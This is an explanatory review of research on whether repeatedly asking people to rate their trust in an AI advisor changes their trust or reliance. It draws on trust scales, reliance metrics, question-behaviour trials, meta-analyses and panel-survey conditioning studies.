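# Does repeatedly measuring human trust in AI change the trust being measured?

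## Trust, reliance and what it means for a measurement to change them

Researchers study trust in AI mostly by asking people about it. Participants work with an AI advisor and then rate how much they trust it, either once at the end of the session or, in studies of how trust develops, after every piece of advice. In surveys and health research, asking people about an attitude or habit sometimes changes it, usually by a small amount. Measurement reactivity is any change in a person's attitude, answers or behaviour caused by measuring them. If trust ratings are reactive, a study that collects thirty of them from each person may partly be recording the effect of its own questions.

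In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) collected thirty trust ratings from each participant, one after each problem. Some participants answered school science questions with two options, such as whether three or four basic units of a DNA molecule encode an amino acid. Others were doctors, who read short case descriptions and chose among four diagnoses. On each problem, the participant first picked an answer alone. A simulated AI assistant then showed its own choice with a confidence figure, and the participant made a final decision. After seeing the correct answer, the participant rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task, taking all the problems so far into account.

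People relied on the AI more after giving higher trust ratings. Srinivasan and Thomason looked at cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, and calculated how often people switched to the AI's answer at each level of their last trust rating. The correlation between trust rating and switching rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across three versions of the task. These figures overstate how well a rating predicts a single decision, because averaging all the cases at each rating hides most of the variation between decisions. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. All of these decisions came just after a trust question.

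### An attitude and an action

Most of this research takes its definition of trust from older work on autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by relying on it. Reliance is what the person then does with the agent's advice, whether they follow it, check it or reject it.

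Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a doctor who has seen an AI assistant get most cases right may feel comfortable with it and intend to consult it on hard cases. On a given afternoon, she still may not use it because she has no time to open it, the effort outweighs the benefit, or she is surer of her own judgement than of the machine's. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much.

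In an early experiment, Bauhs and Cooke (1994) found that information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to its real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023). Asking people about their trust in an AI could in principle also change that trust with little effect on their reliance.

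Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and how well the system performs. Lee and See drew it as a diagonal line on a graph, with capability on one axis and trust on the other. A person above the line trusts the system too much, and a person below it too little. They distinguished calibration from resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a system's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and a user's trust rating drops only from 8 to 7.5 out of 10, resolution is poor, wherever the ratings fall relative to the line. Drawing the line requires an assumption about how trust ratings correspond to capability, since a person who answers "7 out of 10" may not mean "right 70% of the time".

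Papers do not use the words "trust" and "reliance" consistently. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five reasoning questions, one after another, with a language model. In the basic design, the model argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Jones and colleagues describe the first result as people learning to trust helpful models more, but the percentages count changed answers, so they measure reliance.

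### The usual instruments

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it by questionnaire. The most common questionnaire by far is a 12-item scale that researchers usually cite from a 2000 journal article. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, describe more fully how they built it. Seven students of linguistics or English judged 138 candidate words and added new ones. Another 120 people rated how closely the remaining words related to trust or distrust, and 30 more each compared all 435 pairs of the final 30 words. A cluster analysis grouped the words that people saw as similar, and Jian and colleagues wrote a statement for each group. Seven statements are favourable ("The system is dependable", "I can trust the system")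 and five are unfavourable ("I am wary of the system"). Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers commonly reverse the scores on the unfavourable items and average all twelve.

None of this involved anyone using a particular machine, and Jian and colleagues wrote that the scale still needed validating. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires, noted that it is unclear whether the finished statements were tested during the scale's development (*Trust in Automation*, 2025). Later work supports the scale in some respects. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found that scores respond strongly to descriptions of good and bad AI performance. Scharowski and colleagues gave the scale to 1,485 people and found that the answers fit two dimensions, trust and distrust, better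 than the single one Jian and colleagues had proposed. An average of all twelve items may therefore combine two attitudes that can change independently.

The alternative is to ask a single question. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) includes a typical one: "How much do you trust the AI system?", answered on a scale from "Do not trust it at all" to "Trust it completely". The study also has a behavioral measure, an investment game in which participants chose how many of 100 points to send to an AI that might return a share of the tripled sum. In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023), participants rated their trust on a 100-step scale after every trial. Scharowski and colleagues consider single items a weak way to capture a complicated attitude, and results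 are hard to compare between studies when researchers write their own questions.

Researchers use short trust measures because asking twelve items after each of thirty problems would mean 360 ratings. McGrath and colleagues write that the full scale "interrupts and may influence" the interaction, so researchers tend to save it for the end of a block or task. They propose a three-item version for studies that measure trust repeatedly to track how it grows, breaks and recovers. This is a reasonable way to reduce tedium, but it is unclear whether it also reduces the influence on the interaction, because their participants read a description of an AI and filled in the trust scale only once.

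Repeated measurement is also less common than this debate might suggest. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) reports that 88 of the 128 most-cited articles it covers measured trust only once. The concern that repeated measurement changes trust applies mainly to research on how trust changes with experience, which requires more than one measurement.

### Counting reliance

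The simple measures of reliance are all proportions, but differ in which cases they count. Suppose a participant works through 30 two-option problems with an AI that is right on 21 of them.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| First answer already matched the AI's | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| First answer differed, then switched to the AI's | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| First answer differed, and stayed | 3 | 3 | 6 |

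The agreement rate is the share of all problems on which the participant's final answer matches the AI's. Here it is 24 out of 30, or 80%, assuming the participant never abandons an answer that the AI shares. In 18 of those 24 cases, the participant agreed with the AI before seeing its answer, which is why Raees and Papangelis object to treating agreement alone as evidence of how advice affected anyone. The switch rate uses only the 12 problems on which the participant initially disagreed with the AI. The participant switched to the AI's answer on 6 of them, or 50%.

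Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Srinivasan and Thomason count only the disagreements when computing both, which gives 1 out of 4 (25%) for over-reliance and 3 out of 8 (38%) for under-reliance. Counting every case of wrong advice would raise over-reliance in the same session to 67%, because the participant ended up with the AI's answer in 6 out of 9. With only four disagreements where the AI was wrong, one more switch to a wrong answer would double this participant's over-reliance, so Srinivasan and Thomason pool cases across people in their main analysis. Finer measures exist, such as how far a numerical estimate shifts towards the advice.

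Researchers compare effects across different scales using a standardised effect size, d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation (how widely individuals spread around their group's mean). In one study by McGrath and colleagues, people who read about a well-performing assistant averaged 5.22 on the three-item scale, and people who read about a poor one averaged 2.66. The standard deviations were 1.09 and 1.37, or about 1.24 combined, so d is 2.56 / 1.24, or roughly 2.1, which is very large. A d of about 0.2 is conventionally considered small, and with the same spread it would be a difference of a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. An experiment with 30 people in each of two groups would detect a difference that size only about one time in eight, at the usual 5% threshold for significance. Where other fields have found that asking people questions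 changes their responses, the effects tend to be closer to 0.2 than to 2.1.

### What "measuring changes trust" can mean

To tell whether a measurement changes trust, we would compare a participant who has just rated the AI 7 out of 10 after the twelfth problem with the same participant in a session that went straight on to the thirteenth without asking for a rating.

Her attitude may have changed. To give a rating, she had to think back over the AI's record, and perhaps she noticed that it had missed two of the last three. She is now warier than she would have been, and her next rating will accurately reflect that wariness.

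Or she trusts the AI as much as she would have without the repeated measurements, and only her answers have changed. She gives another 7 because she gave one last time, or because it is the quickest way to the next problem. The form of a question can also shift answers. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original Jian scale skews towards positive ratings. That result concerns the questionnaire's design, not repetition, but it is a reason to distinguish ratings from the trust they are meant to measure. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) makes this distinction by modelling when and how people's reported beliefs about an AI change, then examining how those reports relate to delegation, meaning decisions to hand the task over.

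The remaining possibility is that her behaviour changes while her attitude stays the same. Having just typed a 7, she may feel some obligation to take the next piece of advice. Or the interruption might slow her down and make her more careful, so that she relies on the advice less. Srinivasan and Thomason found that over-reliance fell when they made high-trust participants wait ten seconds between seeing the advice and deciding. The comparison is only suggestive, because a trust rating comes after the decision.

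These changes can all happen in one session, but they affect different parts of the data. If measurement changes participants' trust itself, their ratings may be honest but describe an attitude that ordinary users of the system would not have. If it changes only their answers, the ratings are biased but the reliance figures are sound. A change only in behaviour biases the reliance figures and leaves the ratings usable.

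### The person nobody asked

These are hard to tell apart because researchers cannot get a self-reported trust score from someone without asking for it. They can therefore make only two comparisons.

Researchers can compare the behaviour of people who rate their trust with that of people who do not. Srinivasan and Thomason included this comparison, looking at accuracy, switch rate, under-reliance and over-reliance. A difference would show that asking for ratings changed what people did, but not whether it did so by changing their attitude. Finding no difference would not show that the ratings had no effect, since an attitude can change without changing behaviour, as seems to have happened in Bauhs and Cooke's study.

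The other comparison is between the later ratings of people asked often and the ratings of people asked once. Jones and colleagues' participants could serve as the group asked once, since they rated the advisor only in a survey after all five conversations. The comparison would also need a second group that rated the advisor after every conversation. If the final ratings differed, the earlier questions must have had an effect, though it could be on people's attitudes or on their habits of answering. Any effect of being asked for the first time would cancel out, because it occurs in both groups. Even the group asked once would have answered other questions along the way, since Jones and colleagues had participants report confidence in their own answers before and after each conversation.

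One possible way to estimate the trust of people who are not asked about it is to infer it from what they do. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict trust from the course of the interaction, including the AI's recent accuracy and stated confidence. On sessions held back for testing, their best method's predictions had a correlation of 0.51 with the reported ratings, and no method reliably identified moments of high or low trust. All the ratings used to train and test the methods came from people who had answered the trust question, because unasked people give no ratings.

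## Randomised trials that compare people who were asked with people who were not

The most direct way to find out whether a question changes behaviour is to ask it of only some people. Researchers randomly divide a sample into two groups, question one of them, and later record what everyone does. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything else, so a clear difference in behaviour must come from the questions. Psychologists call this difference the question-behaviour effect.

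These trials work best when researchers can measure later behaviour without asking more questions. Clinics, shops and blood banks record who came, so researchers can follow the unasked group without contacting it. That group may get nothing at all, or it may answer an equally long questionnaire about something else, in case filling in any questionnaire would have had the same effect. None of the trials below involved AI, and most concern health, shopping or charity, but they include a group of people nobody asked, which trust research usually lacks.

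### From a charity request to household surveys

*On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (Sherman, 1980) reports the experiment that started this line of research. Participants predicted whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% predicted that they would. When they later received the real request, 31% of the whole group agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. The predictions greatly overestimated how often people ordinarily agree, but making them raised the agreement rate more than halfway from 4% to 49%. Without the group that made no prediction, a researcher comparing 49% with 31% might have concluded that people are fairly good at forecasting their own behaviour.

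The jump from 4% to 31% corresponds to a d of about 1.3, far above what later research has found on average.

Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, studied consumer purchases such as personal computers. Asking people once whether they intended to buy made them more likely to do so. But people with little intention of buying became less likely to buy the more often they were asked. Both effects were weaker among people who already had experience with the product. This is one of the few results in the field about repetition, and it suggests that repeated questions may push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

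Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011), in *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*, tested whether ordinary household surveys change what people do. In five field studies, they randomly chose who would answer questions about health or household finances, then measured the use of a related product without relying on people's own reports. In the three health studies, the survey increased the use of water treatment products and the take-up of medical insurance. In the two studies of small loans, it had no detectable effect on borrowing. Zwane and colleagues suggest that a survey draws people's limited attention to something they had been neglecting. That would explain why they found an effect in the health studies but not the loan studies, since people who need a loan are presumably already thinking about it. A World Bank blog post on the paper also gives an anecdote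 from field staff in Indonesia, who said that taking part in a long-running family survey had influenced what respondents named their babies.

Zwane and colleagues also found that frequent surveys about diarrhoea biased their estimate of how much a cleaner water source improved health. One possible reason is that the questions prompted families to treat their water at home, which left less illness for the cleaner source to prevent.

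Trials of brief advice about alcohol have a similar problem, because they usually begin by asking everyone how much they drink, including the people who will get no advice. In *Can Simply Answering Research Questions Change Behaviour?*, McCambridge and Kypri (2011) reviewed ten trials that had randomly varied these questions, and could pool the amounts people drank in eight. People who answered the fuller set of questions later reported drinking 13.7 grams less alcohol a week, or about one standard American drink, though the uncertainty range just includes zero (−0.17 to 27.6 grams). In the five studies of university students, the difference was 21.8 grams and unlikely to be due to chance. McCambridge and Kypri conclude that control groups have been getting part of the treatment, so researchers may have consistently underestimated the effect of the advice.

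However, all the drinking figures are self-reported. Participants who had filled in a long alcohol questionnaire may have drunk less, or they may have become more careful about what they admitted. The amount participants drank per drinking day did not differ between the groups.

### Asking can tighten the link between attitude and action

Asking people a question can change how closely their behaviour follows their attitudes, even if it doesn't change their average behaviour. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) examined this possibility in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* Companies judge purchase-intention surveys by how well the answers predict later purchases, but they can check this only among people who took the survey. If answering makes people more likely to act on their answers, the survey will look like a better guide to everyone else's purchases than it is.

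To test this, they had to estimate the intentions of people who had never stated any. They worked out how intentions in the surveyed group depended on facts available for everybody, then used those facts to estimate what both groups had intended before the survey. Across three large field studies, the correlation between these estimated intentions and later purchases was on average 58% greater among surveyed people than among similar people who took no survey. For example, if the correlation were 0.30 in the unsurveyed group, it would be about 0.47 in the surveyed group.

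This matters for trust research because the main evidence that trust ratings are meaningful is that they predict reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason found high correlations between trust ratings and switch rates, but only among people who had just typed a rating, and typing it could have produced some of the agreement. Applying Chandon and colleagues' method to an AI advisor would require estimating the trust of users who were not asked. This would probably be difficult, because Srinivasan and Thomason had only modest success at predicting ratings.

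### How large the effect is on average

*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests with nearly 55,000 participants. Each test compared people who had stated an intention or predicted their own behaviour with people who had not. The average effect was d = 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.30. If half of an unasked group would do something, an effect of this size means that about 61% of the group that answered questions would do it.

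The results varied far more than chance would explain. Tests that measured behaviour in a laboratory found an average effect of 0.38, compared with 0.17 in the field. The effect was 0.36 among participants who received an incentive and 0.19 among the rest. The studies with large effects look more like a trust experiment in which paid participants sit at a computer and decide about AI advice moments after a trust question.

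These features tend to occur together, though. Researchers measured behaviour straight after the questions in 91% of the laboratory tests but only 4% of the field tests. Laboratory tests also mostly used a single prediction question. When Wood and colleagues entered all the promising predictors into one model, the laboratory setting and the short delay no longer made a separate difference. Effects were still larger for socially desirable, low-risk behaviours, for very easy ones, and among students.

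A stricter review, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020), found a much smaller effect. It updated an earlier review and included only randomised trials with health-related outcomes. The earlier review pooled 33 trials and found an effect of 0.09. The update added ten trials, for a total of about 104,000 people, and the estimate fell to 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09). If half of the people who weren't asked would act anyway, an effect of 0.06 means that about 53% of those who were asked would act.

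| Average effect (d) | Wood and colleagues, all behaviours | Miles and colleagues, health trials |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Students | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Non-students | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Behaviour recorded objectively | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Behaviour reported by participants | 0.19 | 0.06 |

In both reviews in the bottom two rows, the effect doesn't shrink when researchers use clinic records or count what people take. This is some reassurance that questions do more than teach people to give better-looking answers.

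Miles and colleagues also split the trials by what the questions asked about. Trials that asked only about thoughts and feelings, such as intentions and attitudes, averaged 0.07. Those that asked only about behaviour averaged 0.06, and those that asked about both averaged 0.02. Chance could easily produce these differences, as well as the gap between students and others in this set of trials. The averages varied more by type of behaviour. Two trials on flossing, with 157 people in total, averaged 0.50, and five on physical activity averaged 0.21. Six trials on health screening, with more than 56,000 people, averaged 0.04. Questions about sexual behaviour had an average effect of −0.07, which is not clearly different from zero.

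### The dispute over publication bias and usefulness

If researchers publish their successes but not their failures, small published trials would tend to show large effects and huge ones tiny effects. Wood and colleagues saw this pattern in their data. A standard correction, which estimates how many studies with unfavourable results are missing and fills them in, added 18 hypothetical tests and lowered the average effect from 0.24 to 0.15. They judged the bias "modest rather than severe". They had deliberately left out unpublished work because they needed full details of each study to compare explanations of the effect.

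They also argued that even a small effect could be "hugely valuable in social policy and public health terms", because a questionnaire costs little and can reach a whole population.

Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) objected in a commentary published under the same title. They had worked on the earlier health review that found an effect of 0.09, and pointed out that Wood and colleagues had included non-randomised studies and had not rated the studies for risk of bias. They also thought publication bias was especially likely in this field, because researchers often test the effect of questions as a side project within a larger study and can easily leave it out of the paper if they find no effect. In the earlier review they had found only one preregistered trial, whose plan was public before the results came in, and it found no effect. Two large trials, one on bowel cancer screening and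 one on organ donation, had since found no effect either.

Part of the gap between the two reviews comes from how they sorted behaviours. Wood and colleagues counted blood donation as charitable behaviour, for example, and found an average of 0.29 for health alone. When Rodrigues and colleagues re-sorted their own trials in the same way, their health figure rose from 0.09 to 0.14, which closes only part of the gap. They also argued that an unasked group is the wrong comparison for judging usefulness, because a health service deciding whether to post questionnaires needs to know whether they work better than a posted reminder.

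The 2020 update strengthened the sceptics' case. The six preregistered trials available by then, with about 59,000 participants, had an average effect of −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). The other 37 trials averaged 0.09, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. But the half of the trials with the lowest risk of bias still showed an average effect of 0.07. Miles and colleagues concluded that the effect is probably real but small and inconsistent, and accepted that selective publication could still explain it.

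The preregistered trials are the best evidence available on whether a questionnaire changes what people do months later, and they suggest that on average it does not. They provide less evidence about its effects over the next few minutes. The update gives follow-up times for five of the six trials, ranging from three to six months. Rodrigues and colleagues made what may be the most relevant point in the exchange for studies of trust when they suggested reading Wood and colleagues' results as a warning to researchers. If the effect is largest among students in laboratories, it may matter more as a source of error in experiments than as a way to improve public health.

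That warning depends on the laboratory average of 0.38, which comes from small, mostly unregistered studies, the kind whose results publication bias inflates most. The true laboratory average is probably lower, but nobody has a good estimate of how much lower.

### Why a question might change behaviour

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and these make different predictions about trust in an AI.

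One explanation is that a question makes an existing attitude easier to recall. Someone who has just said they like healthy food has that attitude fresh in mind at the snack table, so it has more influence on what they pick. This explanation predicts that questions strengthen whatever leaning a person already has. *The effect of measuring intent on brand-level purchase behavior* (Fitzsimons and Morwitz, 1996) found this pattern among car owners, who were more likely to buy their current brand again if a survey had asked about their intentions.

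The prediction for an AI advisor is that a trust question will make trusting users rely on it more and wary users rely on it less. Suppose that without questions, the trusting half of a sample switches to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements and the wary half in 40%. With questions, those rates might become 65% and 35%. The average is 50% in both cases, so an experiment that compared only averages would not detect the change.

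In *Why does asking questions change health behaviours?*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2013) tested this explanation with 151 students and staff at an English university. A third of them answered nine questions about eating healthily in the next few weeks, covering regret, intentions and attitudes. Another third answered similar questions about using the internet, and the rest searched for words hidden in a grid of letters. Everyone then saw 160 words one at a time, including "broccoli" and "cake", and pressed a key as quickly as possible to judge each one good or bad. The speed of these judgements was the measure of how easily an attitude came to mind. After an unrelated colour-naming task, participants left through a room with a bowl of fruit and a bowl of chocolate bars, and helped themselves with nobody watching.

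Among the 125 people in the analysis, fruit made up 38% of the snacks the healthy-eating group took and 24% of those the others took. The effect size (d) was about 0.37, close to the laboratory average in the later meta-analysis. The healthy-eating group judged healthy foods 28 milliseconds faster than unhealthy ones, while the others were 45 milliseconds slower on healthy foods than on unhealthy ones. People with a larger speed advantage for healthy foods also took a somewhat larger share of fruit (a correlation of 0.20), and a statistical test indicated that recall speed explained part of the questions' effect on snack choice.

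This is one of the few experiments to measure the proposed mechanism and the behaviour in the same people, but its support for the mechanism is weak. The difference in snacks was barely significant (p = 0.04) after 24 people who took no food were excluded. The experiment randomised who answered the questions but not who was quick to judge "broccoli", so some other difference between people could explain why the quick ones chose fruit. Miles and colleagues gave the experiment a risk-of-bias score of 12 out of 14, the worst of the ten studies they added. In the speed test, everyone, including the control groups, also had to judge whether various foods were good or bad. This may have brought the attitude to mind in people who were not supposed to be asked about it.

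In the 2015 meta-analysis, Wood and colleagues looked for the same mechanism across all 116 tests. Few of the original studies had timed participants' answers, so the team instead multiplied a rating of how favourable participants' attitudes probably were by the share of people who returned the questionnaire. Higher scores were associated with slightly larger effects (p = 0.047), but the scores explained almost none of the variation, and the association disappeared once the model included other factors. The recall explanation also doesn't easily account for effects that appear months later, when any boost to memory should have worn off.

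### Consistency, imagination and new opinions

People may also change their behaviour to match their answers. In the usual version of this theory, a question reminds people of how they ought to act and of the times they didn't. The mismatch causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and people relieve it by behaving better next time.

With an AI advisor, this theory's prediction depends on what people feel they have to live up to. A participant who has rated their trust 8 out of 10 may feel odd rejecting the next recommendation, and one who has rated it 3 may feel odd accepting it. But if a doctor believes that responsible doctors check a machine's work, the trust question may remind her of recommendations she accepted without checking and make her more cautious, whatever rating she gave. The socially approved answer is much less obvious for relying on an AI than for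 voting or flossing, so the theory doesn't firmly predict the direction of the effect.

Wood and colleagues had raters judge how uncomfortable people would feel if they failed to act on their answers. Asking did not have larger effects on behaviours with higher discomfort scores. It affected shopping more than charitable acts, although few people feel guilty about not making a small purchase.

Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2019), in *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, tried to manipulate the discomfort directly. They recruited people online and assigned them to three groups. One group answered 102 questions about six health habits, including exercise, flossing and alcohol. A second group answered the same questions after reading a message that described how much disease healthy living could prevent and ended by urging them to make the healthy choice.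 The control group answered questions about shopping. Four weeks later, 1,534 people completed the follow-up.

The group with the message reported more healthy behaviour than either of the others, scoring about 0.26 standard deviations above the control group on healthy habits. People who answered the 102 questions without the message scored about 0.12 above the control group, which was not a significant difference. Wilding and colleagues took this as support for the dissonance explanation, but it could equally be the effect of a persuasive message about health, because no group read the message without answering the questions. The outcomes were also self-reported, and people who remembered the message may have given healthier-sounding answers four weeks later.

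Another explanation, which goes back to Sherman, is that answering a question about an action makes people imagine doing it. When the opportunity comes, the action feels familiar or likely, so they do it. This explanation predicts more use of an AI after a question such as "Will you follow the system's next recommendation?", because following a recommendation is a specific action that is easy to picture. A question about trust names no action, so it should have a weaker effect or none.

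Wood and colleagues found no support for this account. If imagining the act caused the effects, then effects should be larger when the question is easy to picture and when it closely matches the behaviour that researchers later record. Instead, effects were smaller for questions that raters scored as easier to picture, and the closeness of the match made no difference. Effects did average 0.29 for questions that asked people to predict their behaviour, compared with 0.12 for questions about intentions, but that difference was not significant. The intention studies were also all field studies, mostly with long delays.

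The last possibility is that people had no opinion until they were asked. Feldman and Lynch argued in 1988 that survey respondents often construct an attitude on the spot, which can then guide what they do next. This seems especially plausible for trust in an unfamiliar AI. A participant working through diagnoses may be judging each recommendation on its merits, with no view of the system as a whole. To rate her trust from 0 to 10, she has to form one. The effect on her reliance will depend on how the AI has performed so far. If it has just made two bad mistakes, she may become more cautious, and if it has been right ten times in a row, she may stop checking its recommendations. The effect should be greatest at the first question and among people new to the system.

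Wood and colleagues did not test this account separately. The closest they came was comparing effects by participants' experience. Effects averaged 0.26 for behaviours that participants had never tried and 0.14 for behaviours that all of them had experience with. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. Morwitz and colleagues' finding that questions had less effect on experienced owners also fits the account.

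Overall, Wood and colleagues reported "little support" for the explanations based on recall, dissonance and imagination. This is weaker evidence against them than it sounds, because nearly all the tests relied on outside raters guessing, years later, what participants had felt or pictured, and a correct explanation could fail such a test. Still, researchers have established that questions sometimes change behaviour, but not why, so nobody can predict from theory what effect asking for a trust rating will have.

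### How far the results carry over to trust ratings

The behaviours in these trials are mostly settled habits or occasional decisions, and researchers typically waited before recording them, for an average of 40 days in the trials Wood and colleagues collected. Trust in an AI can change within minutes, as people see it succeed and fail. Because of these differences, a question about trust could have either a larger or a smaller effect than a question about flossing.

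Wood and colleagues found that the effect of asking shrinks as the delay grows. In a trust study, the next decision may come within a minute of the rating, and the next rating will arrive before the influence of the last one has faded. But participants in these studies often learn the right answer after each problem. Seeing the AI get a diagnosis badly wrong is a much better reason to change one's trust in it than being asked to rate that trust, and repeated evidence of this kind could outweigh the effect of asking.

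The larger gap is that these trials rarely tested repeated questions. The average test in the meta-analysis used 1.3 questions about intentions or predictions, and most used exactly one. Wood and colleagues found no sign that more questions have more effect, but with so little variation they were unlikely to detect one. Asking several questions on one questionnaire also differs from asking the same question thirty times in an hour. The results that do involve repetition, from Morwitz and colleagues' study of shoppers and Zwane and colleagues' diarrhoea surveys, both suggest that it matters. Laboratory experiments that ask for a judgement on every trial are closer to a trust study, and in some of them people become more cautious after rating their confidence.

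Trust questions also differ in kind from the ones in these trials, because a question like "How much do you trust this system?" asks for an evaluation. Wood and colleagues excluded studies that asked only for evaluations, such as ratings of customer service. Miles and colleagues did compare health trials by whether the questionnaire included attitude items, and found effects of 0.07 with them and 0.05 without. The questionnaires with attitude items usually asked about intentions too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of stating an attitude.

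These effect sizes give a rough idea of how many people a direct test with an AI advisor would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.38, the laboratory average, an experiment needs about 110 people in each group. For the overall average of 0.24 it needs about 270, and for the 0.06 from the health trials more than 4,300. So if a trust experiment with a few dozen people per group finds no difference between those who gave ratings and those who didn't, it has ruled out only effects much larger than the average in this literature.

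## Panel surveys and diary studies that ask the same people again and again

Most of the trials above questioned people only once. Panel surveys interview the same people every few months or years, and diary studies ask people to report their moods or habits every day. Panel conditioning is any change in people's answers or behaviour caused by taking part in earlier rounds of a panel, which survey researchers call waves. Some of these surveys ask about trust in institutions and in other people, so they are a useful comparison for studies that repeatedly ask about trust in an AI.

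### Telling changed answers from a changed sample

The usual test compares the answers that experienced panel members and first-time respondents give in the same wave. Both groups have lived through the same events, so news of a bank failure, for example, can't explain why one group trusts banks less.

Dropout alone can make returning panel members more trusting, on average, than a fresh sample. Suppose 1,000 people join a panel and half of them trust scientists. By the next wave, 80% of the trusting half return but only 60% of the others, which leaves 400 people who trust scientists and 300 who don't. Now 57% of the returning members trust scientists, compared with 50% of a fresh sample, although nobody has changed their mind. A study of AI users over several sessions could have the same problem, because people who dislike the system have less reason to come back.

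Researchers often try to correct for dropout by giving extra weight to the kinds of people who tend to leave, such as the young. This works only if the young people who stayed think like those who left. Some panels have no fresh group of respondents to compare against. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, which describes an Austrian election panel, instead compared people who had completed up to 23 waves with people who had completed fewer. But anyone who finishes 23 waves may have been an unusually careful respondent from the start.

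Halpern-Manners (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, found a better solution for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Since 2006 it has interviewed each new group up to three times, two years apart. He compared the 2008 answers of 1,536 people who had joined in 2006 and returned in 2008 with those of 1,581 people who joined in 2008 and returned in 2010. Both groups therefore included only people who returned for a second interview. The main difference was that, in 2008, only the first group had taken the survey before.

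He also compared the groups on 19 questions that were new to the survey in 2008. Their answers differed on only one at the usual 5% threshold, about what chance would produce. This suggests that the groups were alike apart from their experience of the survey.

### What moved in the General Social Survey

Halpern-Manners tested 297 questions. If earlier participation made no difference, about 15 should have shown a statistically significant effect at the 5% level by chance, but 35 did. Ten remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%. A later journal article on the same three waves, *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017), also concluded that earlier participation biases answers to at least some questions.

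The table gives some of the differences. The last column converts each one to a standardised effect size.

| Answer in 2008 | Second interview | First interview | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to give information about their phone | 1.2% | 7.9% | −0.32 |
| Public assistance for Black Americans is about right | 53.5% | 43.6% | 0.20 |
| People have a right to make racist speeches in public | 67.1% | 60.8% | 0.13 |
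| Correct answer on whether antibiotics kill viruses | 65.6% | 59.4% | 0.13 |
| Sex before marriage is always or almost always wrong | 34.9% | 30.8% | 0.09 |

The largest change was in people's willingness to share personal details, probably because they had become more comfortable with the survey. They also did somewhat better on several science questions, perhaps because they had looked up the answers. Those gains were consistent, but none was individually significant after correction for multiple tests. Attitudes changed less predictably. There was no clear difference when a second version of the question about assistance for Black Americans was put to different respondents in different words.

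The survey also asked how much confidence people had in 13 institutions, including the military, banks, medicine, the press and the scientific community. Confidence did not differ clearly between the groups for any of the 13. The closest was the military, with a p-value of 0.07. Three questions about whether other people are generally trustworthy, fair and helpful had p-values between 0.12 and 0.21.

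This is the most direct evidence here on whether earlier questions change trust, and it suggests no large effect. With about 1,000 people in each group, the comparison would usually detect a difference of six or seven percentage points but would often miss a three-point difference. It also tests the effect of very little prior questioning, a single interview two years earlier. In a separate experiment on questions about illicit behaviour, Halpern-Manners questioned people again after either a month or a year, and found that conditioning was most pronounced when the surveys were close together. If the same holds for trust, we can infer little from a null result over two years about trust ratings given two minutes apart.

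### Whether questions firm up opinions

Comparing averages could miss a change in how carefully people have thought about their answers. The central idea of *Attitudes over time* (Sturgis, Allum and Brunton-Smith, 2009) is the cognitive stimulus hypothesis, which holds that an interview prompts people to think about its subject afterwards. They may discuss it with friends or follow the news more closely, and arrive at the next interview with a considered opinion instead of one they make up on the spot.

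If this hypothesis is right, people in later waves should say "don't know" less often, their answers to related questions should fit together better, and they should give more similar answers from one wave to the next. All three could happen without changing the average answer. *Panel conditioning and scale reliability*, an earlier paper on the British Household Panel Study, looked for this kind of change because most researchers already thought conditioning had a negligible effect on overall percentages.

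In a study of an AI advisor, a participant who expects another trust question might similarly start keeping track of the AI's mistakes. Her ratings would then become steadier and better informed than those of someone who uses the system without being interrupted by trust questions.

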